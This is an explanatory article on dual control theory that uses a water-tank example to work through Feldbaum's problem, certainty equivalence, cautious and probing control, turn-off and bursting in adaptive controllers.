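# Dual control: acting on a system while learning how it works

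## What is the dual control problem?

Dual control is the problem of steering a system while still learning how it responds. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, posed it in 1960 within control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a machine or process near a desired condition by adjusting its inputs in response to its measured outputs. The problem is called "dual" because each input both moves the system and yields a measurement that carries information about it. The input that moves the system best often yields little information, and an informative input can push the system away from where it should be.

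A driver in an unfamiliar car faces a mild version of the problem. Braking hard on an empty road makes the ride rougher, but it teaches her how sharply the car stops before she has to rely on the brakes in traffic. The tradeoff is easier to measure when there is only one quantity to control. Suppose an operator must keep the water in a tank at a mark on the wall. Once a minute, she opens a valve by some number of turns, one way to let water in or the other way to let it out, and the valve then closes by itself. She can read the level exactly but does not know how many centimetres it moves for each turn.

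### A model with one unknown

In symbols, her task is

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + noise

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, present a system of this form as perhaps the simplest example of dual control. Here k counts the steps, which are minutes in the tank example. The state x(k) describes the system at step k and carries over to the next step; for the tank it is the distance of the water from the mark, so the target is zero. The control action u(k) is the number of turns. The coefficient a determines how much of a deviation remains at the next step if nobody intervenes. For the tank it equals 1, because water that is four centimetres too low stays that low. A deviation would fade on its own if a were between 0 and 1, and grow if a were above 1.

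The gain b determines how strongly, and in which direction, an action moves the state. The noise represents everything unpredictable, such as uneven demand for the water, and follows a bell curve with mean zero and a known variance Q. The tank and its valve form the system, which control engineers call the plant. The controller is whoever or whatever picks the actions. It knows a and Q but has to learn b, which stays constant.

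Each step adds a penalty of x(k)² + U·u(k)², where U sets how heavily large actions are penalized, and the controller tries to minimize the expected total. Because of the squares, one miss of four centimetres adds as much as sixteen misses of one centimetre. Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2020) treat the version that fits the tank, with a = 1 and U = 0. The value of learning depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the penalties add up. An operator whose shift ends in one minute gains nothing by learning about the valve, while an operator with a hundred minutes left can use the knowledge for the rest of her shift.

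### How an action changes what the controller knows

The controller's knowledge of b takes the form of a belief, a probability distribution over the values that b might have. Here the belief is another bell curve, with a mean (the current best estimate) and a variance (how unsure the controller is). Each step supplies evidence. Subtract a·x(k), which the controller knows, from the new state, and what remains is b·u(k) plus noise. Divide that by the action, and the result is a reading of b whose error is the noise divided by u(k). A large action therefore gives a sharp reading and a small action a blurred one. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, combines the reading with the old estimate in a weighted average, with more weight on whichever is more precise. For the variance, the formula that Klenske and Hennig give comes down to

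1 / (new variance) = 1 / (old variance) + u(k)² / Q

Suppose the water is four centimetres below the mark. The operator's best estimate is that each turn of the valve moves the level by two centimetres, with a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. She gives the valve two turns and the level rises by five centimetres, or 2.5 centimetres per turn. Because she used two turns, this measurement gets four times the weight of her old estimate, so her estimate moves to 2.4 and its variance drops from 1 to 0.2. Half a turn would have lowered the variance only to 0.8, and no turn would have left it at 1, however long she watched the water.

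Control theorists call this influence of present actions on future uncertainty the dual effect. The square in the formula means that two turns of water out are as informative as two turns in. It also means that good control tends to produce poor data, because a level close to the mark needs only small actions, which reveal little about the valve.

Suppose the tank's level is exactly on the mark. If the operator leaves the valve shut, the expected squared miss a minute later is 1, all of it from noise, and she learns nothing about b. If she gives the valve one turn, she halves the variance of her estimate of b, but the expected squared miss rises to 6. Whether the better estimate justifies the larger miss depends on how many corrections she will have to make later and how much the estimate improves each of them.

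A dual controller has to track both the state of the system and its belief about how the system works. Åström calls the two together the hyperstate. For the tank, the hyperstate consists of the water level, the estimate of b and the variance of that estimate, and the controller needs nothing else from its records. The hyperstate is harder to control than the tank alone, because the water level responds linearly to the valve while the variance follows a formula with u² in the denominator. Klenske and Hennig attribute much of the difficulty of optimal dual control to the combined dynamics being nonlinear even when the physical system is linear.

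### Feldbaum's four papers

Feldbaum (1913–1969) worked in Moscow, in a Soviet school of automatic control with strong ties to mathematics. The Institute of Control Sciences' biographical page, *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, credits him with explaining the general problem of optimal control to the mathematicians around Lev Pontryagin in the early 1950s. He also organised a Laboratory of Search and Self-Adjusting Systems, which built the first multi-channel optimisers, machines that look for the best setting of several inputs at once. Such a machine has to disturb a process to improve it, so the question of how much to disturb it naturally arose there. Fradkov and Polyak's survey of adaptive and robust control in the USSR describes a surge of research on adaptation, learning and pattern recognition from the 1960s onward and lists Feldbaum among its main contributors.

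Feldbaum's theory of dual control appeared in the journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* between September 1960 and February 1961. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) began by comparing the basic problems of control with those of communication theory. A controller, like a radio receiver, must infer something from noisy signals, but it can also alter the signals that will reach it later. The paper introduced the idea of dual control and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal closed-loop system, one in which measurements feed back into the actions. *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) derived the general form of the optimal algorithm, first for open-loop systems and then for closed-loop ones, and compared the two solutions.

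*Theory of dual control* (1961) then worked through two cases. In the first, the controller stabilises a linear plant and is penalised for its mean-square error, much as the tank operator is. In the second, it searches for the lowest point of a plant whose output follows a parabola. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended the algorithm to plants with memory and with several inputs and outputs.

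Medvedev's *О теории непараметрических систем управления* (2013), a paper on control without a known equation for the plant, restates Feldbaum's formulation. In it, noise corrupts the signal that specifies the desired output, the measurement of the actual output, and the action on its way to the plant. A further disturbance acts on the plant and depends on unknown parameters, for which the controller has a prior probability distribution. Each step brings a loss that depends on the actual and desired outputs. The controller must find the strategy that minimizes the total risk, which is the expected sum of these losses. The strategy may use everything the controller has observed and done, and it may be random, specifying only the probabilities of the possible actions. The running model keeps only one source of noise and one unknown, and adds the memory that Feldbaum's basic version of the plant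 lacked.

Medvedev also quotes the sentence that gives the theory its name, in which Feldbaum wrote that control actions must be "to a certain extent investigating, but, to a certain extent, directing". In a later paper, *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum wrote of combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the plant to the required state. A single action can serve both purposes. When the operator of the tank gives the valve two turns, the whole adjustment is both an experiment and a correction.

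Feldbaum's solution in principle was dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman had set out in a 1957 book. The calculation starts at the last step, finds the best action for every situation that could exist then, and works backwards one step at a time. In dual control, each situation must be a hyperstate. The value of an early action then includes the benefit of the better decisions it makes possible later, so the calculation determines how much to investigate and how much to direct.

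Tse (1974) reported in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that in most situations nobody could solve the dual control problem numerically. Feldbaum had anticipated this difficulty in 1963, in a passage that *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduces, where he called the development of approximate methods "the most important problem for the immediate future".

### Passive and active learning

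A controller can handle an unknown gain without learning. Its designer picks one fixed rule that works tolerably for every plausible value of b. Engineers call such a design robust. It is predictable, but, as Klenske and Hennig note, it sacrifices performance, because a rule that is safe for the strongest valve will be sluggish with a weak one.

A passively learning controller updates its belief after every measurement and bases its next action on the updated belief, but it does not consider what that action will reveal. Tse calls such learning "accidental". Even a sophisticated controller can learn passively. In one of Tse's examples, the controller plans all its remaining actions at every step, assuming that no more measurements will arrive. It carries out the first action, takes a measurement, and plans again. This controller accounts for its uncertainty and keeps updating its belief,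 but its planning ignores the information its actions will provide.

An actively learning controller takes its own future learning into account when it plans. The operator of the tank, for example, would predict that if she gives the valve three turns now, her estimate of its gain will have a variance of 0.1 a minute from now, and she would consider this when choosing how far to turn it. Tse distinguishes passive from active rules for choosing actions by the information they use. Both use past measurements and their accuracy, but an active rule also uses which measurements are still to come and how accurate they will be, so it can anticipate them and choose actions that make them useful.

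The word "passive" has changed slightly in meaning since Feldbaum's book *Optimal control systems* (1965), which has separate chapters on "independent (passive)" and "active" storage of information. Feldbaum used it for problems in which information accumulates independently of what the controller does. Later writers use it for controllers that do not plan to influence the information they receive, though they may well do so.

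If the model and the prior belief are right, the best active plan never has a higher expected cost than the best passive one, because an actively learning controller can use any passive rule. In some problems, though, actions don't affect future uncertainty, so planning for learning doesn't lower the cost.

The problem resembles choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. But a bad pull only costs a coin and doesn't change the machines, while a bad turn of the valve leaves the water at a worse level, which is where the next minute starts. Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* lists other differences: actions can change later opportunities to learn, measurements are often incomplete, and the real plant may behave in ways the model leaves out.

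### Three candidate actions

Suppose the water is four centimetres low, the operator estimates that each turn of the valve raises it by two centimetres, the variance of her estimate is 1, and turning the valve carries no penalty. The certainty-equivalent action is the one that would be best if her estimate were exactly right. Here it is two turns, which would bring the water to the mark. She would give two turns whether her estimate came from years of experience with this valve or from a guess.

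The cautious action allows for the uncertainty but looks only one step ahead. Two turns overshoot the mark by two centimetres if the gain is three centimetres per turn, and fall short by two if it is one. A smaller action leaves the water slightly low on average but narrows the spread of outcomes. The best compromise here is 1.6 turns, which lowers the expected squared miss from 5 to 4.2. If the estimate were the same but less certain, the cautious action would be smaller still.

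Probing control also takes into account how much the next reading will improve later actions. With time left on her shift, the operator turns the valve further than 1.6, because a larger action gives a more precise estimate of the gain, which she uses for later corrections. When the water is already at the mark, certainty-equivalent and cautious control both leave the valve shut, so that minute provides no new evidence about the gain. A probing controller may open the valve anyway, if it is uncertain enough about the gain and the horizon is long enough for the improvement in later control to outweigh the disturbance.

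## When can a controller act on its best estimate and ignore its uncertainty?

In a large class of problems, no controller can do better than to treat its best estimate as the truth, however poor that estimate is. Economists proved this before Feldbaum posed the dual control problem, and control theorists have since worked out when it does not hold.

### Planning with expected values

According to the notes *Certainty equivalence*, the term "certainty equivalence" comes from a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon, though Henri Theil had shown a similar result two years earlier. Simon's theorem concerns someone who must make a series of decisions without knowing the future, such as a paint factory manager who sets each month's production before the orders come in. A complete strategy would set production in every month for every possible history of orders. Simon showed that the manager can skip that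 calculation if her costs are quadratic and the equations connecting production, orders and stock are linear. She can replace each future order by its expected value, solve the problem as if nothing were uncertain, and carry out the first month's decision, which is the same one the best complete strategy would have given her.

Theil (1957) generalised the theorem in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. The theorem covers only the first decision. Theil explained in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that the planner makes the next decision by repeating the procedure a period later, "because by that time the second period will have become the first".

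Acting on the best estimate in this way depends on the penalty being the square of the miss. The slope of a squared miss is proportional to the miss, so the expected slope depends on the mean of the unknown quantities and not on their spread. The best action is the one that makes the expected slope zero, so the spread does not affect the decision. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that more uncertainty makes the decision maker worse off by a constant amount but does not change the decision rule.

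Simon and Theil assumed that the decision maker knows the model completely, apart from the random disturbances, and that her actions don't affect the uncertain quantities. The factory manager's production decisions affect neither the orders nor what she will learn about them. An operator who doesn't know how her valve responds lacks a complete model, and the way she moves the valve affects what she learns about it.

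### A known valve and a noisy gauge

Suppose the tank operator knows that each turn of her valve moves the level by exactly two centimetres, but her gauge is unreliable. Each reading equals the true level plus a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with variance R. This is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem because the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

Her belief now concerns the level and not the valve. It has a mean, the estimated level, and a variance P. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, updates the variance in two stages. Over the minute, the old error carries over and new disturbances add to it:

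M(k+1) = a²·P(k) + Q

Then the new reading reduces the variance:

1 / P(k+1) = 1 / M(k+1) + 1 / R

The action u does not appear in either line. The operator knows how much water her valve let in, so when she raises the level by four centimetres, she raises her estimate by the same amount and its error doesn't change. With a = 1, Q = 1 and R = 2, a variance of 1 grows to 2 during the minute and the reading reduces it to 1 again, whether she leaves the valve shut or gives it ten turns. She could therefore calculate the variances for her whole shift before it began.

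The expected square of the level equals the square of its expected value plus its variance, and the operator's action changes only the expected value. If she estimates that the water is four centimetres low, two turns bring the expected level to the mark. The expected squared deviation a minute later is then 2, half from her present uncertainty and half from new disturbances. A better gauge would lower that figure, but she would still give two turns. With a penalty on turning the valve, she would correct only a fraction of the estimated deviation, the same fraction as if the gauge were perfect. Working backwards from the end of the shift gives the same result at every step, because the future cost is a quadratic function of the estimate plus a sum of variances that no action can change.

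Derpich and Yüksel (2022) note in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that the argument still holds when the noise does not follow a bell curve, as long as the dynamics and the measurements are linear, though the estimates become harder to compute.

### Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse turned this reasoning into a general condition. They kept the linear dynamics with known coefficients and the quadratic cost, but allowed any kind of sensor, including one that rounds its readings or works only in some places. What matters is the variance of the controller's error, given everything it has measured and done:

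P(k) = E[(x(k) − estimate of x(k))² | measurements up to step k, actions before step k]

When the state consists of several quantities, P(k) becomes a covariance matrix, a table that also records how the errors vary together. The actions have a dual effect of second order if P(k) depends on them. They have none if every sequence of actions gives the same P(k) as doing nothing. Similar definitions of higher order cover other features of the error's distribution, such as its lopsidedness. Feldbaum called a system without the dual effect "neutral", according to *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023).

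Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that certainty-equivalence control is optimal for every choice of penalties on the state and the action if and only if the actions have no dual effect of second order. With this theorem, an engineer could determine whether a controller may ignore its uncertainty by checking whether its actions affect the variance of the state estimate.

If there is no dual effect, the certainty-equivalent action is optimal. Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof of the converse was accepted for nearly half a century before Derpich and Yüksel found a gap in it. The proof splits the expected future cost into two parts. The first has the same quadratic form it would have if the controller could see the state exactly, and the certainty-equivalent action minimizes it. The second, β, is the cost of future estimation errors. If the certainty-equivalent action minimizes the sum, then either β does not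 depend on the action or β happens to have its minimum at that action. To rule out the second case, Bar-Shalom and Tse varied U, the penalty on the present action. Raising U shrinks the certainty-equivalent action but does not move the minimum of β, which does not depend on U.

But the certainty-equivalent action is a multiple of the estimated deviation, so if that estimate is zero, the action is zero for every U, and β can have its minimum there as well.

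Derpich and Yüksel built a counterexample on this gap, and it can be adapted to the tank. The operator knows how her valve behaves, but her only sensor is a float switch that works every other minute and shows only whether the water is above or below the mark. At the start, the switch is not working, and her estimate of the deviation is zero with a variance of 1, so the certainty-equivalent action is to leave the valve shut. A minute later, the variance has grown to 2 and the switch works. If she left the valve shut, the water is equally likely to be above or below the mark, and the reading cuts the variance to about 0.73. If she gave the valve one turn, the switch will show "above" 92 percent of the time. She learns less from such a predictable reading, and the expected variance after it is about 1.41.

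So her action does affect what she learns, and she learns most by doing nothing, which is also the certainty-equivalent action. The problem ends after one more adjustment, so nothing she learns later matters. Certainty equivalence is therefore optimal for every choice of penalties, even though there is a dual effect.

A small change to the example can separate the certainty-equivalent action from the most informative one. If the operator had expected the water to start four centimetres low, a penalty on turning the valve would have made the certainty-equivalent action leave the expected level below the mark. The switch would still have been most informative with the expected level exactly at the mark, so the best action would have been between the two.

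*Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) gives an example in which the conflict is large. The sensor can send only three symbols, which indicate whether the state is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6. The state starts at 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, and a miss at the end counts a hundred times as much as a miss on the way. The certainty-equivalent first action is about −1.3. It moves the expected state to 0.7, where the sensor will send the middle symbol nine times out of ten. The optimal first action is only about −0.5, because it leaves the state near the threshold at 1.6, where the symbol gives the controller much more information for its last correction.

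The same paper proves that certainty equivalence becomes optimal again if the designer can freely choose the sensor's thresholds at every step, together with the control rule. The designer can then shift the thresholds to account for each known action, so the controller gains nothing by steering the state to where the sensor works well.

### A weaker condition

Bar-Shalom and Tse's definition requires the error variance to stay the same under every possible sequence of actions. Derpich and Yüksel's replacement compares only the control rules in a chosen set, which must contain the certainty-equivalent rule and an optimal rule. If every rule in the set leads to the same average error variance, the certainty-equivalent rule is optimal.

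They illustrate the difference with a sensor that is exact within a certain range and noisy outside it. The starting water level and the disturbances are bounded, and the ordinary control rule always keeps the level within that range. An extreme turn of the valve could push the level out of range and make the next reading noisy, so the system has a dual effect under the 1974 definition. The new condition disregards such a turn because no sensible rule would make it.

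However, an engineer must know that the set contains an optimal rule before she has found one. This is easy to show for the gauge, because the ordinary rule does as well as a controller with perfect measurements could. In harder problems, showing it may take as much work as solving the problem directly.

### How an action comes to affect the variance

An unknown parameter does not in itself create a dual effect. Suppose the operator has a perfect gauge and knows how much water her valve lets in, but the tank leaks at a steady, unknown rate. After each minute she subtracts the old level and the water she let in from the new level, which gives her a reading of the leak with error variance Q. The valve setting does not affect this variance. She can therefore treat the leak as part of the state, estimate it, and let in enough water to replace the expected loss, and this certainty-equivalent policy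 is optimal.

An unknown gain is different because it multiplies the action. When the operator predicts the next level, her error is

(b − estimate of b)·u(k) + noise

A larger action therefore makes the next level less predictable, but it also leaves the operator less uncertain about b, because the formula for the variance of b includes u². An unknown coefficient a has a similar but less direct effect. The error in a reading of a is the noise divided by x(k), so she learns more when the water is far from the mark, and that distance depends partly on her earlier actions.

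Certainty-equivalence control is not optimal in general. It can do serious damage when the estimate is poor, though in many linear problems its average cost can still approach the best possible over a long horizon.

Even when the gain is unknown, learning about it can be worthless for a particular decision. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a model with no dynamics, in which the controller chooses u and measures an unknown gain θ times u, plus noise. A measurement moves variance from the controller's uncertainty about θ to its next estimate of θ. Suppose the current estimate is 2 with a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. Choosing u = 2 will lower the variance of θ to 0.2, but the new estimate can't be predicted beforehand and will be scattered around 2 with a variance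 of 0.8.

Write m for the estimate and P, from here on, for its variance, and suppose the future cost were m² + P. Its expected value would be 4 + 1 = 5 without the measurement and 4.8 + 0.2 = 5 with it, so the information would be worth nothing. If the future cost were m² + 3P, the measurement would lower it from 7 to 5.4. For smooth cost functions J(m, P), Wang and colleagues prove that information has no value anywhere exactly when

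∂J/∂P = ½ · ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, with variance in place of time. Its solutions are the functions for which the future cost is the average, over the belief, of the cost the controller would incur if it knew θ. Learning θ would then not lower the expected future cost. The result covers only a single decision with a given future cost, and only when the certainty-equivalent action also minimizes the immediate cost. With an unknown valve it does not, as the cautious choice of 1.6 turns showed.

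Sensors can create a dual effect even when the controller knows every parameter. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a very small example. The state starts near 0 with a variance of 1, each unit of action moves it by one unit, and disturbances raise the variance to 2 before the next measurement. The measurement noise has variance 1 + x², so the sensor gets worse with distance from 0. If the controller stays at 0, the noise variance is 1. If it moves to 2, the noise variance is 5. The expected information is

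½ · ln(1 + 2 / noise variance)

which comes to about 0.55 nats for staying and 0.17 for moving. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but it uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. When the belief is a bell curve, a gain of 0.55 nats means that its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 1.73. A gain of 0.17 nats shrinks it by a factor of only 1.18.

Active inference is a theory of agents whose objective includes a reward for expected information. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries showed that such agents have no reason to explore in an ordinary linear-Gaussian system, because every action earns the same information reward. Corva identifies this with the absence of a dual effect, and shows that noise that varies with the state is enough to give the agents a reason to explore. The calculation uses a simplified filter that evaluates the noise at the predicted state, and Corva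 leaves open whether the exact belief has a dual effect in Bar-Shalom and Tse's sense. In Corva's example, the target state is 0, which is also where the sensor works best, so control and measurement would conflict only if the sensor worked best somewhere else, such as at 5.

### Neutrality, separation and certainty equivalence

Neutrality, separation and certainty equivalence are easy to confuse because the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem has all three. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, examined them separately on two simple problems with known solutions. Neutrality means that the controller's actions do not affect how uncertain it will be. Separation means that the controller needs nothing from its data except the current estimate, so engineers can design the estimator and the control rule independently. Certainty equivalence requires separation,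 and the control rule must also be the one that would be best if there were no uncertainty.

Versions of the tank show how they come apart.

| Problem | Neutral? | Separation? | Certainty equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known valve, noisy gauge, squared misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known valve, noisy gauge, overflow costs more than shortfall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known valve, float switch, level expected to start at the mark | No | Yes | Yes |
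| Unknown valve gain | No | No | No |

Suppose that, because of the risk of overflow, each centimetre above the mark is three times as bad as each centimetre below it. If the variance of the next level is 2, the operator should aim about 0.95 centimetres below the mark, which leaves a one-in-four chance of ending above it. With perfect knowledge she would aim at the mark. She still needs only her estimate, because she can calculate the variance in advance. If she doesn't know the valve's gain, she also needs the variance of her estimate of the gain, and that variance depends on how far she has turned the valve before.

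Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem in which linear control rules are not the best. The cause is different in this case because two controllers act on different information and cannot share it.

Jacobs and Patchell concluded that outside linear-quadratic problems a control law may need extra terms, called caution and probing. When the operator aims low to avoid an overflow, she is using only caution. She has no reason to probe, because nothing she does with the valve will make the gauge more informative. If the gain is unknown, she may need both caution and probing, and they can require opposite changes to the same turn of the valve.

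## Why can a careful controller stop learning?

A cautious controller takes smaller actions when its estimates of the system are less certain, and it learns less from smaller actions. We can see how far this can go in the running model, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + noise, with a penalty U on the square of each action. Here m is the operator's estimate of the gain b, and s (the P of the heat equation) is the variance of that estimate.

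### Where the two rules come from

If the operator took m for the true gain, she would expect the next state to be a·x + m·u, and she would choose the u that minimizes

(a·x + m·u)² + U·u²

Setting the slope to zero gives the certainty-equivalent action:

u = −a·m·x / (U + m²)

To allow for her uncertainty, she has to average the squared miss over all the gains she considers possible. The average of b² is m² + s, which is more than m², because values spread around a mean have a larger average square than the mean itself. The expected cost of the next step is therefore

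(a·x + m·u)² + s·u² + Q + U·u²

She can do nothing about Q. The term s·u² is the extra spread in the next state that comes from turning a valve she doesn't understand. It grows with the square of the turn, and when she includes it, the best action becomes the cautious one:

u = −a·m·x / (U + m² + s)

The variance s is added to U in the denominator, so uncertainty about the valve has the same effect on this one decision as a higher penalty for turning it. When U is zero, the cautious action equals the certainty-equivalent action times m²/(m² + s). A variance of 1 barely reduces the action if the estimate m is 10, but cuts it to a fifth if m is 0.5. The economist William Brainard derived the same kind of reduction for policymakers in 1967.

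*Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) gives the rule for a controller that must also estimate a. The product a·m in the numerator becomes the product of the two estimates plus the covariance of their errors, which measures how much the errors vary together.

The two rules agree once s reaches zero, but Ritschel (2026) points out in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* that both can still be wrong, since a controller can be certain of a wrong estimate. Conversely, if the estimate happens to be correct while s is still large, the certainty-equivalent action is perfect and the cautious one is too weak.

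### When caution pays

Suppose that a = 1, U = 0 and Q = 1, and that the water is ten centimetres too high. The operator estimates that each turn of the valve moves the level by half a centimetre, with a variance of 1, so there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the valve works in the opposite direction to what she expects.

The certainty-equivalent action is −20, or twenty turns out, and the cautious action is −4. If the true gain is 1.5 and we ignore the noise, twenty turns lower the water by thirty centimetres, to twenty below the mark. Four turns lower it by six centimetres, to four above the mark.

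Klenske and Hennig describe such overshoots as common when a certainty-equivalent controller starts up or when the parameters change. The operator could have foreseen the danger from her own belief. It implies an expected squared miss of 400 after twenty turns, 100 if she leaves the valve shut, and 80 after four turns, plus 1 for noise in each case. With no penalty on actions, the certainty-equivalent action is expected to do worse at the next step than doing nothing whenever the standard deviation of the estimate is larger than the estimate itself.

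In this case the operator loses almost no knowledge by being cautious. Twenty turns reduce the variance from 1 to about 0.0025, and four turns reduce it to about 0.06, which is low enough. After either, the next correction brings the water to within a millimetre of the mark, ignoring noise. The cautious operator could learn because the water was far from the mark, so even a fifth of the full correction was a large action.

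### When caution stops the learning

Now suppose that the water is only one centimetre too high and that the operator knows almost nothing about the valve. Her estimate is still 0.5, but its variance is 100, so the valve is nearly as likely to work in one direction as in the other. The noise variance is still 1. The formula for her uncertainty after the next reading, rearranged from the one for 1/variance, is

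s' = s·Q / (u²·s + Q)

| | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Action | −2 | about −0.005 |
| Expected squared miss a minute later | 401 | about 2 |
| Variance of the gain estimate afterwards | about 0.25 | about 99.75 |

The operator learns much more from the reckless rule than from the careful one. Two turns will probably throw the water many centimetres off, but they give her a good idea of what the valve does. One two-hundredth of a turn is safe but teaches her next to nothing, so a minute later she faces the same problem knowing little more than before. In the limiting case Klenske and Hennig describe, the cautious action goes to zero and the new variance approaches the old one as s grows without bound. Control theorists call this turn-off.

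The drop of 0.25 in the variance is no accident of these numbers. An action u lowers the variance by u²s²/(u²s + Q), which is always less than (u·s)²/Q. Under the cautious rule, the size of u times s can never exceed the size of a·m·x, because s is also in the denominator of the rule. So a cautious action always lowers the variance by less than

(a·m·x)² / Q

For the operator this limit is 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 if her variance were a million. The limit depends on the estimated gain and on the water's distance from the mark, which is why learning stalls when either is near zero.

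If the gain is constant, the variance can stop falling but can't rise. Uncertainty can lead to more uncertainty only if the gain changes. Suppose the valve clogs and clears, so that its gain takes a small random step every minute, and each step adds 0.3 to the variance. Start with m = 0.5, s = 1 and the water one centimetre off. The cautious action is 0.40 turns. The reading lowers the variance to 0.86 and the drift raises it to 1.16, so the next action, for the same deviation and the same estimate, is only 0.35 turns. She learns less from that action, so the variance rises again and the next action is smaller still. Her readings can lower the variance by at most 0.25 a minute, while the drift adds 0.3, so the variance never comes back down on its own.

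A large deviation ends the turn-off. If a sudden demand for water moves the level ten centimetres from the mark, the limit rises a hundredfold, and she makes larger turns and soon relearns how the valve behaves. She then holds the level close to the mark with small turns, and if the gain drifts towards zero, the turn-off can happen again. The problem is worst in plants whose gain can change sign, because the gain has to pass through zero to do so. One example is a plant whose output has a peak, where more input raises the output on one side and lowers it on the other.

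How much turn-off worsens control depends on what the system does when nobody controls it. With a = 0.5, deviations fade quickly, and a valve that stayed shut forever would give an average squared deviation of 1.33, against 1 for an operator who knew the gain exactly. With a = 0.9, the shut valve would give 5.3. In the tank, where a = 1, the level wanders further and further until the deviation is large enough to force the operator to act.

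### What engineers observed

Researchers discovered turn-off while working on adaptive control, the design of controllers that re-estimate the plant while they run it. Åström traces the observation to a 1970 paper he wrote with Björn Wittenmark. Wittenmark then devoted a report to the effect, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

Wieslander and Wittenmark (1971), in *An Approach to Adaptive Control Using Real Time Identification*, built a controller that treated the unknown parameters as extra state variables. This usually makes the estimation problem nonlinear, but they chose a model structure that kept it linear and a criterion that allowed an exact formula for the action. Åström cites this paper, among others, for extensive simulations of the cautious and certainty-equivalent rules on plants with constant or slowly varying parameters.

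In 1975 he concluded that both rules had proved useful when the parameters were constant. Certainty-equivalent regulators were already running in paper mills, on an ore crusher and as the autopilot of a supertanker. But both rules had trouble when the gain changed sign. When the gain was close to zero, the certainty-equivalent controller produced very large control signals, because it divides by the estimated gain, while the cautious controller's signal could be "zero for long periods of time".

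Half a century later, Ritschel's lecture similarly describes the cautious controller as suitable for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

A cautious controller can turn off even when the unknown parameters are constant. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simulated a simplified linear model of helicopter vibration with constant parameters, in which the controller has to reduce several vibrations with several inputs at once. The cautious controller turned off in many instances.

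### Bursting

A controller can also fail in the opposite way, by running quietly for a long time and then suddenly sending the output into large swings before settling down again, even though the plant hasn't changed. Engineers call this bursting. It begins in the quiet period, when the data no longer constrain the estimates.

Suppose the operator has to estimate both a and b, whose true values are 1 and 2, and she has settled on the correct rule of half a turn for every centimetre of deviation. From then on, she can learn from her records only that this rule works. Estimates of 0.5 and 1 would fit them just as well, as would 2 and 4, or any other pair in which a is half of b. Åström shows that this happens under any constant feedback of this form. Because the action is always the same multiple of the state, she cannot separate their effects using the data.

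Every such pair leads to the same half turn per centimetre, so the estimates can drift along this line without visible harm. Many adaptive controllers give old measurements less weight so that they can follow changes in the plant. This makes the drift easier, because the informative data from the start-up period lose influence and noise then moves the estimates.

The harm appears when the estimates get close to zero. Suppose they have slid to 0.05 and 0.1, and noise then shifts each by 0.05, to 0.10 and 0.05. The certainty-equivalent rule is now two turns per centimetre, four times the correct number. Water one centimetre too high ends up three centimetres too low and, a minute later, if the estimates haven't changed, nine centimetres too high. Errors of the same size around the true values would have changed the rule only from 0.50 turns to 0.54. The large swings reveal a lot about the system,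 so the estimates soon return to near 1 and 2. The water level then settles, and the estimates start to drift again.

A cautious controller is partly protected here if it tracks the covariance. Suppose its variance for b is 1 and the covariance implies that any error in a is probably half the error in b. Åström's formula then gives 0.504 turns per centimetre at the same bad estimates, because the uncertainty doesn't affect the ratio the controller needs. Another remedy, which Åström suggested in 1975, is to fix the estimate of b and estimate only a. That removes the line along which the estimates slide, but the designer has to know the gain's sign and rough size.

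Bursting can occur without noise. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström reduces it to a plant with one unknown coefficient, with a true value of 1.5, and a small constant push that the controller's model leaves out. The controller tries to hold the output at 1. With a push of 0.9, the output settles at exactly 1, but only because the estimate of the coefficient has risen to 2.4 to compensate for the push. Each step now multiplies any deviation by 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so the deviation changes sign each time and dies out slowly.

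With the settings Åström uses, a push above about 0.95 makes deviations near the target grow instead of dying out, and the output starts to oscillate. The push is negligible compared with these large swings, so the estimate falls back towards 1.5 and the cycle starts again. An engineer watching only the output would see it steadily improve and would miss that the estimate was getting worse.

Åström also gives a random version, in which sensor noise affects the estimates and, through them, the coefficients of the control loop. Even in the simplest such system, the output takes extreme values far more often than it would if it followed a bell curve. When the noise in the coefficient is strong enough, the system still pulls the output back towards zero on average, but the variance of the output is infinite, so a long calm record is poor evidence that the next swing will be small.

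Varying the target to keep the data informative doesn't always prevent bursting. Espana and Praly (1993) report that an earlier study had blamed bursting on target signals with too little variety to pin down all the parameters. They show that bursts can continue even under a sufficiently varied signal if it has too little energy.

### Why tuning does not help

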